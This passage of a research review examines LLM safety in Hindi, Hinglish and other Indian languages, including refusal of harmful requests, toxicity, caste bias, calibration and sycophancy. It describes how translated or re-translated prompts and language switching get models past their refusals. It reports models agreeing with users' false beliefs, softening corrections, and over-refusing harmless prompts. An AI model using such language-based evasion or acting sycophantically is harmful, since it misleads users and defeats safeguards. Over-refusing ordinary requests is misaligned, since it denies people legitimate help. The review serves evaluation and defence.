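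The judge may have overcounted refusals. When people checked 600 responses in the low-resource languages, they disagreed with the judge on 45, including 32 that only the judge had labeled as refusals.

Garbled wording can also raise the failure rate. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama failed to refuse 15 percent of their translated Hindi prompts, but 48 percent after they translated the prompts back into English and then into Hindi again. The language and script hadn't changed. They think the altered phrasing made it harder for the model to recognize harm. Repeated translation could also have made the requests vaguer, leaving less to refuse.

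### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation fits some results better than others.

| Explanation | Result it predicts | Result it struggles to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harm signal | Boosting the signal restores many refusals | Qwen often complies even after a boost |
| Coverage mismatch | Failures rise when two well-covered languages are mixed | Later tests of mixed European languages found small effects |
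| Tokenization | Converting romanized health questions to native script restores accuracy | Phi's failures rise sharply in mixed German |
| Overlooked harmful words | Hostile words lose influence when a response turns harmful | Translating context words does more damage than translating hostile ones |
| Limited competence | Models give irrelevant responses and refuse harmless requests | Models give fluent, harmful responses |

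None of these studies measured the harm signal in Hinglish or romanized Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues propose that romanization destroys the signal and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, but they examined activations only for plain translations.

A better experiment would give a model each harmful request and a similar harmless one in English, Hindi in Devanagari, romanized Hindi and Hinglish. If the model can't answer the harmless request, it probably doesn't understand that form of Hindi. If it answers the harmless request well but its internal harmfulness score for the harmful one is lower than in English, its signal for harm is weak in that form. If the score matches English and the model still complies, the failure happens after the model detects the harm.

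Tokenization needs its own test, because converting text to another script changes both how it is tokenized and how familiar it is to the model. Researchers could give the model the same romanized sentence split into different tokens. Any change in the harm score would then have to come from the tokenization. For the attribution analysis, they could measure each word's influence on the same output in both languages, such as the opening words of a refusal, so that a change in the response couldn't cause the drift.

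To test whether a model fails in Hinglish because it saw too few Hinglish safety examples, researchers could train one copy on Hinglish refusals and another on the same amount of ordinary Hinglish conversation. If only the first copy refused more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, the original model lacked safety examples. If both copies improved equally, it mainly needed more Hinglish training of any kind.

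## Does a model avoid and recognize abuse, including caste and religious abuse?

Researchers test separately whether a model writes abuse and whether it recognizes abuse. They also test for stereotypes, since a model that never writes a slur may still rate a caste stereotype as the most likely end to a sentence. The best evidence that safety training in English carries over to Hindi concerns the text that models write.

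### Toxic text that models write

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a text and scores how it continues. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,000 such openings in each of 17 languages, ranging from harmless to highly toxic. The Hindi openings came from real web pages, but the team added translations for nine other languages because the source data had too little toxic text in them. Models wrote ten continuations for each opening in a subset of 5,000 per language. The team scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated Google service that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1.

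GPT-3.5 Turbo, Aya 101 and the Bloomz models all wrote highly toxic continuations in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues suspect that the models were pretrained on too little Hindi and given too few Hindi safety examples. But at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, average toxicity was only slightly higher in the languages with the least data (0.216) than in those with the most (0.197).

Part of any difference between languages may come from the scoring. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduced Aya 101, translated non-toxic English prompts into 13 other languages, including Hindi. The prompts consistently scored as more toxic in some languages than in others. Since every version came from the same English prompts, either the translations or the scorer must have added the difference.

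A model can also score low on toxicity because it writes poorly. The smallest Bloomz model had the lowest toxicity, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Jain and colleagues think it scored low because its continuations were short and weak. The high Hindi scores were a good reason to worry about models of that period, but they are poor evidence about current assistants, because people rarely ask an assistant to continue a hostile web page.

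### How far English training reduces toxicity in Hindi

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) give the strongest evidence that safety training in English transfers to other languages, in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation to avoid and a harmless one to prefer, and used no examples in other languages. They tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts that professionals either translated from English or wrote to draw out abuse specific to a culture.

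Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt in 17 languages, including Hindi. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

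The four larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted less than 2 percent of their parameters to save computing power.

Li and colleagues report that mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, though they plot the results by language without giving a number for Hindi. They attribute the smaller drop in Hindi to how differently mGPT represents Hindi and English. They measured that difference by testing how often the model's internal representation of a toxic prompt in another language could be used to identify the same prompt in English. Toxicity fell further in languages where this worked more often, with a correlation of 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

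If that explanation is right, transfer to Hindi should be better in current models, whose Hindi is far stronger than mGPT's. Repeating the experiment on a newer open model would test this and would take little time, since the original training took less than 12 hours for mGPT and about a day for most of the larger models.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT. They used a classifier trained on English comments to identify 36 of its 196,608 neurons (individual computing units) that promoted toxic words. Several of these neurons promoted related words in many languages. Turning all 36 down reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, so mGPT evidently produces abuse in different languages partly through the same neurons.

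However, the training itself may work differently. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied the same training method in four other models and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of its effect. The rest came from shifts spread across the network. Both results can be true, because turning down a few neurons could reduce toxicity even if training mostly reduces it in another way. If so, the 36 shared neurons explain less of the transfer to other languages than the 2024 paper suggests.

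The training did not seem to damage the models' Hindi, but the evidence for this is weak. BLOOM-7.1B scored 27.55 percent on a Hindi version of a general-knowledge exam before the training and 27.50 percent after it. Guessing on that four-option exam would give about 25 percent, so the model had little knowledge of this kind to lose.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (June 2026) used both toxicity tests but left out Hindi. They retrained versions of Llama in European languages. On their main test, which uses harmful requests, training the 8B model only in English cut its average rate of harmful responses across 12 languages from 59.4 to 2.5 percent. They started with a Llama whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, so the English examples may have restored earlier safety training in the other languages instead of extending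 new training to them.

Li and colleagues' result is better evidence because they started mostly from models without safety training. It shows that training on English examples can reduce toxic writing in other languages, including Hindi to some degree. They did not check separately whether the training reduced culture-specific abuse, so a model could still write a caste slur even if it avoids translated English insults.

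### Recognizing abuse in Hinglish

Indi-RomCoM, the romanized test set from June 2026, includes a task where models label a text as toxic or non-toxic and explain why. The toxic and non-toxic items are balanced, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Das and colleagues report that most of the models scored below 50 percent, and call this a critical safety gap.

Scores below 50% are hard to explain by poor comprehension alone, because a model that couldn't read the text and labeled everything "non-toxic" would still get half the answers right. Some failures may instead come from the form of the answer. Das and colleagues told models to reply in the language and script of the input, but counted only exact matches with the expected label. A model that replied with a Hindi word for "toxic", or declined to discuss the text, could have recognized the abuse and still received no credit.

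"Toxic" is also broader here than in ordinary moderation. The toxic items come from Toxic Matrix, which is also where Garg and colleagues got their harmful requests. A polite request for help with fraud is harmful, but a model could reasonably classify its language as not abusive.

It isn't clear whether the abuse was in Hinglish. The example in the paper's main text is a mixed Hindi and English insult calling someone a worthless loser. But according to an appendix, the team mixed languages only in the expected label and explanation, and not in the toxic input, to preserve its meaning. If the appendix is right, the task tests whether a model can discuss abuse in Hinglish more than whether it can spot abuse written in Hinglish.

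The team's measurements of mixing raise the same doubt. Their index gives the share of English words replaced by Indian-language ones. The target for the lightest level was 0.15 to 0.35, but the toxicity task scored 0.85 at that level, 0.81 at the middle one and 0.98 at the heaviest. The three levels therefore can't show how recognition changes as mixing increases.

Das and colleagues blame English safety training for the low scores, but they report results by task only for the mixed versions, so readers can't see how well the same models did on each task in English. Averaged over all seven tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7 percent in English and 61.2 percent with the heaviest mixing. If its toxicity score dropped by about as much, much of the difficulty would have been there in English too.

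The overall results also seem to contain an error. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical averages and standard deviations at every level of mixing, even though they come from two companies and several generations. At least two of those rows are probably wrong.

A company should test a general chat model before using it to moderate Hinglish, and Indi-RomCoM is a reasonable argument for doing so. But it doesn't show how often the model would miss a real insult. Measuring that would require abusive and harmless messages written by Hinglish speakers, English versions of those messages, and scoring that accepts a correct answer in any language.

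### Harms that English tests leave out

English safety tests rarely cover caste or the kinds of rumors that circulate in Indian elections. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri designed IndicSafe (March 2026) to cover these harms. Researchers familiar with the region wrote 500 prompts in English, drawing on news reports and real online abuse. Native speakers then translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages, aiming to preserve each prompt's intent rather than its exact wording.

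The set includes 45 prompts each on gender and caste discrimination, religious hatred, political manipulation and health misinformation. Other prompts cover conspiracy theories, hate speech, dangerous instructions and ambiguous cases, and 125 are harmless controls. Ten models answered every prompt once in each language, producing 60,000 responses. GPT-4o labeled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

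Overall, 50.5 percent of responses were safe, 18.7 percent unsafe, 18.4 percent refusals and 12.4 percent ambiguous. The table gives each model's percentages across all 12 languages. The last column is Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's measure of how consistently a model's responses received the same label in different languages.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
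| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 | 77.1 |
| Command A | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 56.9 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 13.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 56.4 | 8.7 | 22.7 | 12.2 | 66.6 |
| Command R | 33.8 | 33.5 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 58.0 |
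| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 63.8 |

The overall averages mean little because the models differ so much. Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5, both small and old, produced just over half of all the unsafe responses. Without them, the share of responses that were unsafe falls from 18.7 to 11.5 percent. The newest models in the table date from 2025, so results for current assistants could be quite different.

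The judge's instructions also put factually incorrect answers in the same "unsafe" category as offensive or manipulative ones. A weak model that gets a harmless question wrong in Odia can therefore receive the same label as one that insults a religious minority.

Models did better in Hindi than in most of the other languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a higher share of safe responses in Hindi and Marathi, and more ambiguous responses and refusals in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Five models gave ambiguous responses to about a third or more of the Odia prompts, including Qwen 1.5 at 53.8 percent. None of the ten highest rates of ambiguous responses was in Hindi.

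Some of that ambiguity may come from the test's limit of 200 tokens per response. Many tokenizers probably split Odia and Kannada into more tokens than Hindi, so the limit would cut those answers off sooner. In one of the paper's examples, the judge labeled a Kannada answer about religious conversion ambiguous because it was incomplete. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap between Hindi and these languages.

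Hindi did better on some measures, but Qwen 1.5 refused 33.6 percent of the harmless control prompts in Hindi. That was the second-highest rate for any model and language, after Mistral-7B's 61.6 percent in Punjabi.

The results on caste and religion are less detailed than the study design would suggest. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that over 60 percent of responses to political and religious prompts were either unsafe or refusals, and describe this as caution. But refusing to write religious hatred is the opposite of writing it, and the combined figure doesn't show how often each happened.

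The paper's leading example about caste is confusing for a similar reason. The judge labels the model's response, but the paper applies the labels to the user's question. It says that a question about whether Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranked caste group, are superior was "unsafe" in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi, and concludes that users could get around safety controls by changing languages. Read as labels for the responses, these results mean that the model gave the harmful answer in English and Hindi, and that a user who switched to Odia would have received a safe or ambiguous one.

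The automated labels may also miss some caste abuse. In a review of 400 responses, people found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labeled safe, including some that promoted caste stereotypes, and 15 harmless ones that it had labeled unsafe. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators most in Hindi, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Agreement was lower on gender and caste prompts (0.61) than on dangerous instructions (0.71).

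A bigger limitation is that none of the 60,000 responses are to the English originals, so IndicSafe can compare Hindi with Odia but can't show that a model handles caste worse in Hindi than in English. The small models that Banerjee and colleagues tested did badly on sensitive Indian subjects even in English. Safety training may therefore have included few examples about caste in any language, in which case translating the existing English examples into Hindi would not fix the problem.

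### What 12.8 percent agreement means

IndicSafe's best-known result is that responses to the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. A prompt counts as agreement only if a model's responses in all 12 languages receive the same label, so a single exception makes it a disagreement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that safety judgments diverge for nearly 90 percent of prompts when the language changes, but this does not mean that switching from Hindi to Bengali changes the outcome nine times out of ten.

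Suppose the first version of a prompt receives the label "safe", and each of the other 11 versions has an 83 percent chance of matching it, independently of the rest. The chance that all 11 match is 0.83 multiplied by itself 11 times:

0.83^11 ≈ 0.129, or about 13 percent

A model can therefore give matching results in most pairs of languages and still have very low agreement across all 12. Adding more languages would lower that agreement even if the model's behavior didn't change. The assumed 83 percent is within the 58.0 to 84.8 percent range of consistency that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report for individual models.

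But it is near the top of that range. The average for the ten models is about 69 percent, so if the versions were independent, agreement across all 12 languages would be about 2 percent (0.69^11). Real agreement was higher because the versions aren't independent. Good models probably answer a simple factual question safely in every language, while a provocative question about religion may produce several different labels. Agreement across all 12 languages is therefore probably concentrated in the easier prompts.

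Not every disagreement is a safety failure. The judge's instructions define a safe response as one that is harmless or contains an appropriate refusal, but "refusal" is also a separate label, so two equally good refusals could get different labels and count as a disagreement. The models also answered each prompt only once per language, with some randomness. Asking the same question twice in Hindi would have shown how much of the disagreement was unrelated to language.

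Some of the inconsistency between languages is still too large to dismiss. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri measured how evenly each model's responses to a prompt in the 12 languages were divided among four labels, from 0 (all the same label) to 2 (an equal number of each). Command R scored 1.96 on a prompt asking it to explain why only one caste is intelligent. With 12 responses, only a split of four, three, three and two gives this score, so at least two responses were unsafe and at least two were safe. For a Hindi speaker, it would be more useful to know how often the Hindi response was unsafe when the response in another language was not.

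### Stereotypes about caste and religion

A model can hold a stereotype without writing anything abusive. Researchers usually test for stereotypes by checking which of two sentence endings the model assigns a higher probability. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, August 2026) uses this test with 2,604 prompts in English, Hindi, Hinglish, Bengali, Marathi and Tamil. The prompts cover caste, religion, region, spoken language, social class and combinations of these. According to Bhatnagar, two earlier Indian tests covered fewer languages, with only one in Indian-BhED and two in IndiBias.

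One example sentence describes a Sikh's nature in trivial matters, with one word left blank. The options are "quarrelsome" (the stereotype), "compromising" (its opposite) and "sleep" (meaningless). GPT-4o translated the prompts, and bilingual reviewers corrected them. Six open models then assigned a probability to each option. The bias score measures how much more likely the stereotype is than its opposite under a given model.

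| Language | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.46 |
| Hindi | 1.41 |
| English | 1.40 |
| Marathi | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 1.38 |
| Hinglish | 1.30 |

Hinglish had the lowest score, but safety training probably isn't the reason. One of the six models was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mainly on English and released in 2019 without safety training. Bhatnagar suggests that models have seen too little Hinglish to form strong associations in it. A model that doesn't recognize a caste's name in a Hinglish sentence has no basis for favoring the stereotype about that caste.

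The difference may also not be real, because Hinglish did not differ significantly from Hindi or the other Indian languages in the statistical tests. English differed significantly from all five, and Bhatnagar concludes that it produced the least bias, although its average score is higher than those of Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish. A few very high English scores could explain the conflict, since they would raise the average but have little effect on the tests, which compare ranks. If so, which language looks less biased depends on whether averages or ranks are compared.

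The scoring method makes small differences even harder to interpret. When a model prefers the opposite of the stereotype, Bhatnagar counts that as zero instead of a negative number. If a model's preferences on four sentences are +2, −2, +1 and −1, they average zero, so the model has no overall preference for stereotypes. But the method scores it as (2 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75, which the paper classes as mild bias. A language can therefore score higher just because the model's preferences vary more in it.

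A model may assign a higher probability to "laborer" than to "CEO" after a caste name partly because "laborer" is the more common word, and translation can change which word is more common. Comparing the same pair of words across many groups would help separate the stereotype from the effect of word frequency.

Bhatnagar also tested four closed embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search and don't write replies. These models showed the opposite pattern, with the strongest stereotypes in English. A search tool built on one might link a caste name more closely with "dirty" than with "educated", but the result isn't evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would answer a question about caste.

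The meaningless third option could help show whether the low Hinglish score reflects weak comprehension. If models preferred a sensible ending to "sleep" as reliably in Hinglish as in English, they would probably understand the sentences, and the low score would be better evidence of less stereotyping. If they often preferred "sleep" in Hinglish, the low score would mostly reflect confusion. Bhatnagar included the option as a check against random choices but does not report its results by language.

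## Is a model as truthful and as willing to disagree in Hindi?

Tests of honesty also have to separate bad behavior from confusion. If a model tells a Hindi speaker that antibiotics cure a viral fever, it may lack the knowledge, have misread the question, or be agreeing with something the user said. Researchers therefore check separately whether a model gets facts right, recognizes false statements, is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and sticks to a correct answer when the user believes something else. Giving in to the user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy.

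### Telling ignorance from giving in

A wrong answer counts as sycophancy only if the model knew the right one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore looks only at questions that a model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion. Asking in two languages helps to separate the causes further:

| Neutral question in English | Neutral question in Hindi | Hindi question from a user with a false belief | Likely problem |
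|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The knowledge doesn't carry over, or the model misreads Hindi |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model gives in to the user |

To find out whether models give in to a user's false belief more often in Hindi than in English, researchers have to ask each question with and without the false belief in both languages. Most of the tests below leave out at least one of these four versions.

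Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, built a system that compares a model's knowledge across several languages to decide whether it should answer or abstain. Accuracy improved by 71.2 percent in Bengali and 15.5 percent in English, presumably relative to the model's original score. But agreement between languages doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because a model may have learned the same myth in more than one language.

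### Facts and trick questions

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) collected 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, and tested 14 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters on 10,265 of them. It calls an answer in the wrong language a "language hallucination", and an answer in the right language that doesn't match the reference answer a "factual hallucination". This is broader than the usual meaning of hallucination, which is false content that a model presents as fact. A mistake in algebra therefore counts as a hallucination, and "I don't know" scores no better than an invented answer.

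The models did best in English, and Hindi came first among the Indian languages. Terdalkar and colleagues plot most scores by language without giving a number for Hindi, but they do give averages for questions that contain an error, such as one that asks who the Prime Minister of Gujarat is, although Indian states have chief ministers. On a scale from 0 to 1, models averaged 0.57 on such questions in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. In mathematics they averaged about 0.23 in every language, so the gap between English and the Indian languages was much larger where the model had to notice a problem in the wording.

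Terdalkar and colleagues describe the true/false questions as the easiest, but models averaged about 0.52 on them. True and false statements were balanced, so guessing would score 0.5. The average includes some very small models and covers all five languages, so it is weak evidence about Hindi in particular. Still, it suggests that many of these models couldn't reliably recognize a false statement in any language.

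Strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are. On general facts, the average score was 0.06 to 0.14, depending on the subject, when answers had to match the reference exactly. It was three to six times higher when the scoring allowed small spelling differences and corrected for answers in the wrong language. Even the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered in the wrong language 29 percent of the time, which is annoying for a Hindi speaker who doesn't read English but isn't dishonest.

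Stronger models lose very little knowledge in Hindi, judging by their scores on the translated Global-MMLU exam. Claude Opus 5.5's Hindi score is 99.2 percent of its English score, and Sonnet 5.5's is 98.5 percent. Anthropic ran the exam at the highest effort setting, so the gap may be larger in everyday use. The exam is also multiple choice, whereas most BHRAM-IL questions require the model to produce the answer itself. Still, when a current Claude model misleads someone in Hindi about a standard school or professional subject, it probably has the right answer available.

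### Confidence that doesn't fall far enough

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90 percent confidence should be right. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of 25 open decision models in November. These are language models adapted to give a probability for each option, for example when a guard model decides whether a request is harmful.

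The models' average accuracy was 4.8 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English on the same items, but their confidence was only 2.9 points lower. Of the 25 models, 24 were more overconfident in Hindi. Du and colleagues also found the confidence level above which each model's English answers were 95 percent accurate. Hindi answers above that same level were 91.3 percent accurate. Out of 1,000 answers accepted this way in each language, about 50 would be wrong in English and 87 in Hindi.

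The problem is worse in Tamil, where accuracy fell to 90.0 percent, and milder in Spanish, where it fell to 93.4 percent. Setting a separate level for each language helps, and 200 labeled examples were enough to bring average accuracy across the non-English languages back to 94.7 percent. But the models then answered only 73 percent of questions, compared with 85 percent in English.

Du and colleagues also found that models did better on test items translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items, in all 23 combinations of test and language they compared. On human-translated items alone, the Hindi loss was 5.9 points. Terdalkar and colleagues translated most of their questions with Gemini and had people review about a tenth of them, so BHRAM-IL may understate the gap between English and Hindi.

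Chat users don't see these probabilities, so they judge confidence from wording such as "definitely" or "I'm not sure". There is less evidence about wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o used confident wording, it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. No comparable figure for Hindi seems to exist. Models can also be too unsure, as when they dismissed clear health questions in romanized Hindi as too vague to answer.

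### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The only sycophancy test built specifically for Hindi is small. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested four open models on 50 prompts in English and 50 in Hindi. In each prompt, a user states a belief and asks a question, and the model chooses between a truthful answer and one that agrees with the user. The models chose the agreeable answer 0 to 8 percent of the time in English and 16 to 21.7 percent in Hindi.

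Sattigeri attributes most of the gap to culture. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate was 0 percent in English, 2 percent in a literal Hindi translation and 16 percent in a "culturally adapted" version. Most of the adaptations made the Hindi more formal, for example by changing *mujhe lagta hai* ("I think") to *mera maanna hai* ("I believe").

But in several of the paper's examples, the English user also says "I believe", which the literal translation weakens to "I think". The adapted Hindi is arguably the more faithful translation. If so, the fair comparison is between 0 percent in English and 16 percent in Hindi, and the experiment can't show that culture matters more than language.

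The difference between 2 and 16 percent is also only seven prompts, and some of the test's answers are doubtful. The test treats hockey as India's national sport, although the government has never officially declared one. It also counts "India has only 28 states" as the sycophantic answer, although India does have 28 states (the preferred answer adds the eight union territories). Llama's reported 21.7 percent doesn't match its results by category, which add up to 10 of 50 prompts, or 20 percent. The paper's figures for human agreement differ by model and always equal 100 minus the model's sycophancy rate, so they probably don't measure agreement between people.

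A much larger test had mixed results. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured which of two fixed responses to each prompt had the higher probability under the model, one that agreed with the user or one that disagreed or refused. They covered 38 languages and classed Hindi among 14 low-resource ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts where the agreeing response had the higher probability.

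| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages, including Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.1 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 37.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| Sarvam-M (24B) | 20.5 | 19.5 |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were about as likely to agree in both groups, although Shah and colleagues call the effect universal. Mistral's large increase may not apply to Hindi, which has far more training data than many low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues also report that languages written in Devanagari tended to have lower rates of agreement than their other characteristics would predict.

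The test measures agreeableness more than truthfulness. Many of the prompts concern opinions on subjects such as entertainment, and on dangerous subjects the preferred response may be a refusal. Shah and colleagues also didn't first check whether the model had the relevant knowledge, so some of the agreement may have been due to a lack of it.

A model should still give in when the user is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to false beliefs because they give the user's claim too much weight as evidence, and not only because they seek approval. They warn that training a model to defer less could also make it worse at accepting valid corrections. A Hindi test should therefore include users who correct the model's mistakes as well as users who are wrong.

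### False assumptions about cancer

Health questions often contain a mistaken belief that the user never states. For example, someone may ask how to cope with a side effect they wrongly think every patient gets. In *Safer in Translation?*, Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) had native speakers translate 500 cancer questions of this kind into Hindi and four other Indian languages. GPT-4o judged whether each response corrected the false assumption. The table gives the Hindi results in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's average scores.

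| Model | Corrected | Partly addressed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.5 | 35.5 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.1 | 19.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 14.0 | 1.5 |

The paper also lists English correction rates of 1.5, 15.4 and 5.8 percent for the same three models. Palnitkar and colleagues copied these rates from the original test and warn that they aren't directly comparable with the Hindi ones, so the figures don't establish that GPT-4o is more than 14 times as likely to correct a cancer myth in Hindi as in English.

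How the English questions were created probably explains much of the difference. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) generated them with instructions to use false assumptions that are hard and can trigger errors in language models. If it kept the questions that models failed in English, the English scores would be low by design, and almost any rewording, including a Hindi translation, would make the questions look easier. Each language had only one translator, so the translations may also have made some hidden assumptions more obvious, despite instructions to avoid this.

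Comparisons between the Indian languages are more useful. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 47.5 percent of the assumptions in Hindi, 22.0 percent in Marathi and 10.0 percent in Tamil. GPT-4o corrected between 78.0 and 85.6 percent in all five languages. The much smaller gaps in the stronger model are encouraging for newer models, but older or smaller ones may still serve Tamil speakers badly.

The exact Hindi rates call for some caution because none of the three matches a whole number of responses out of 500. IndicSafe's health-misinformation prompts don't provide the missing comparison with English either, because its models didn't answer them in English.

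### Corrections that are easy to miss

The best comparison between Hindi and English is *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026), which tests seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 537 false academic statements in each of five languages. In one version, the user asks whether the statement is true. In the others, a student or professor mentions it while asking for search terms or papers. If a model rejects a statement when asked directly but doesn't challenge it in another version, it had the knowledge to correct the user but didn't use it.

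Most models pushed back less when users asked for help than when they asked for a fact check. Across all languages, 65.3 percent of responses to requests for help contained some pushback, and 29.4 percent mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, told users clearly that they were wrong less often in Hindi than in English. Most Hindi responses that pushed back did so only indirectly.

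An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labeled these phrases. Its Cohen's kappa with native Hindi speakers was 0.75, compared with 0.87 between the speakers, so the labels are reasonably reliable. But a phrase labeled "indirect" can still be clear. One Hindi phrase with that label translates as "I would like to correct one small thing", which many Hindi speakers would recognize as a polite way to say that something is wrong.

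Whether indirect corrections work in Hindi is unknown. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated false statements as inaccurate 46.7 percent of the time after a clear correction and 28.7 percent after an indirect one. For Chinese speakers, only a mixture of agreement and indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. The researchers left out Hindi because models didn't consistently produce natural-sounding responses in it. The Chinese result is a good reason not to assume Hindi speakers would respond as English speakers did.

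The study took its statements from MMMLU, OpenAI's translated exam, but its Hindi-speaking authors found that the exam's Hindi looked like archaic machine translation and was sometimes ungrammatical. In a blind comparison of 50 items, they preferred one of two newer versions made by Gemini 83 percent of the time, so the study used new translations. Anthropic uses a different translation, Global-MMLU, but a poor translation could make any model look less knowledgeable in Hindi than it is.

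### Warmer replies in Hindi

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), a study of real conversations, points in a similar direction. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as giving advice about a job. The sample was split equally across three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 15,500 conversations per language. Claude itself labeled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, were present in each conversation.

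Anthropic then reduced the values to four scales, based on which ones tended to appear together. One runs from warmth, which includes encouragement and positive framing, to rigor, which includes accuracy and transparency. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, Anthropic found that Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Claude used more polite language, humor and praise for the user's ideas in its warmer replies, and it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence in its more rigorous ones.

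The effect is probably modest for any single conversation. The four scales together capture only 15 percent of the variation in values. Anthropic's text doesn't give the size of the gap between Hindi and English, but it describes differences between models as small relative to the variation between conversations. Those models differ from the average by up to 0.24 standard deviations on the scales. If average warmth in two languages differed by 0.2 standard deviations, and scores followed a bell curve, a random conversation in the warmer language would be warmer than a random one in the other language about 56 percent of the time. The actual gap between Hindi and English could be larger or smaller.

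Some of the difference between languages may come from the labeling. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule it out completely. Hindi marks respect in its pronouns and verb endings, so the labeling model might classify ordinary politeness as warmth.

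These results don't show that Claude is less truthful in Hindi, because the tasks had no single right answer and the labels record which values a reply expressed, not whether its claims were true. They do suggest that Claude may criticize a weak business plan less when someone asks for feedback in Hindi than in English. Anthropic doesn't know why the languages differ, and it leaves open how much of the difference is desirable, since conversational norms vary between languages.

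### Fewer tests than for refusal

Several studies of refusal put the same harmful requests to a model in Hindi and English, and Anthropic has published separate Hindi rates for three fairly strong models. For sycophancy, only *Pushback in a Haystack* runs a comparable test on strong models, and it uses statements from academic exams. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on the medical rumors, government schemes or religious claims that people in India ask about. The tests above also use single prompts, so they don't show whether a model gives in after a user insists two or three times.

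There is even less evidence on Hinglish. Llama-3.1's sharp drop in faithful answers outside English is one of the few results on factual answers in Hinglish, but it comes from an older model and artificial text. No published test appears to measure sycophancy or calibration in Hinglish. The results for Hindi may not carry over, because the formal phrases that seemed to make models more agreeable in Sattigeri's test are uncommon in casual chat. A model might give in less often in Hinglish than in formal Hindi, or more often if it has trouble understanding the message.

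## Can filters or extra training close the gap?

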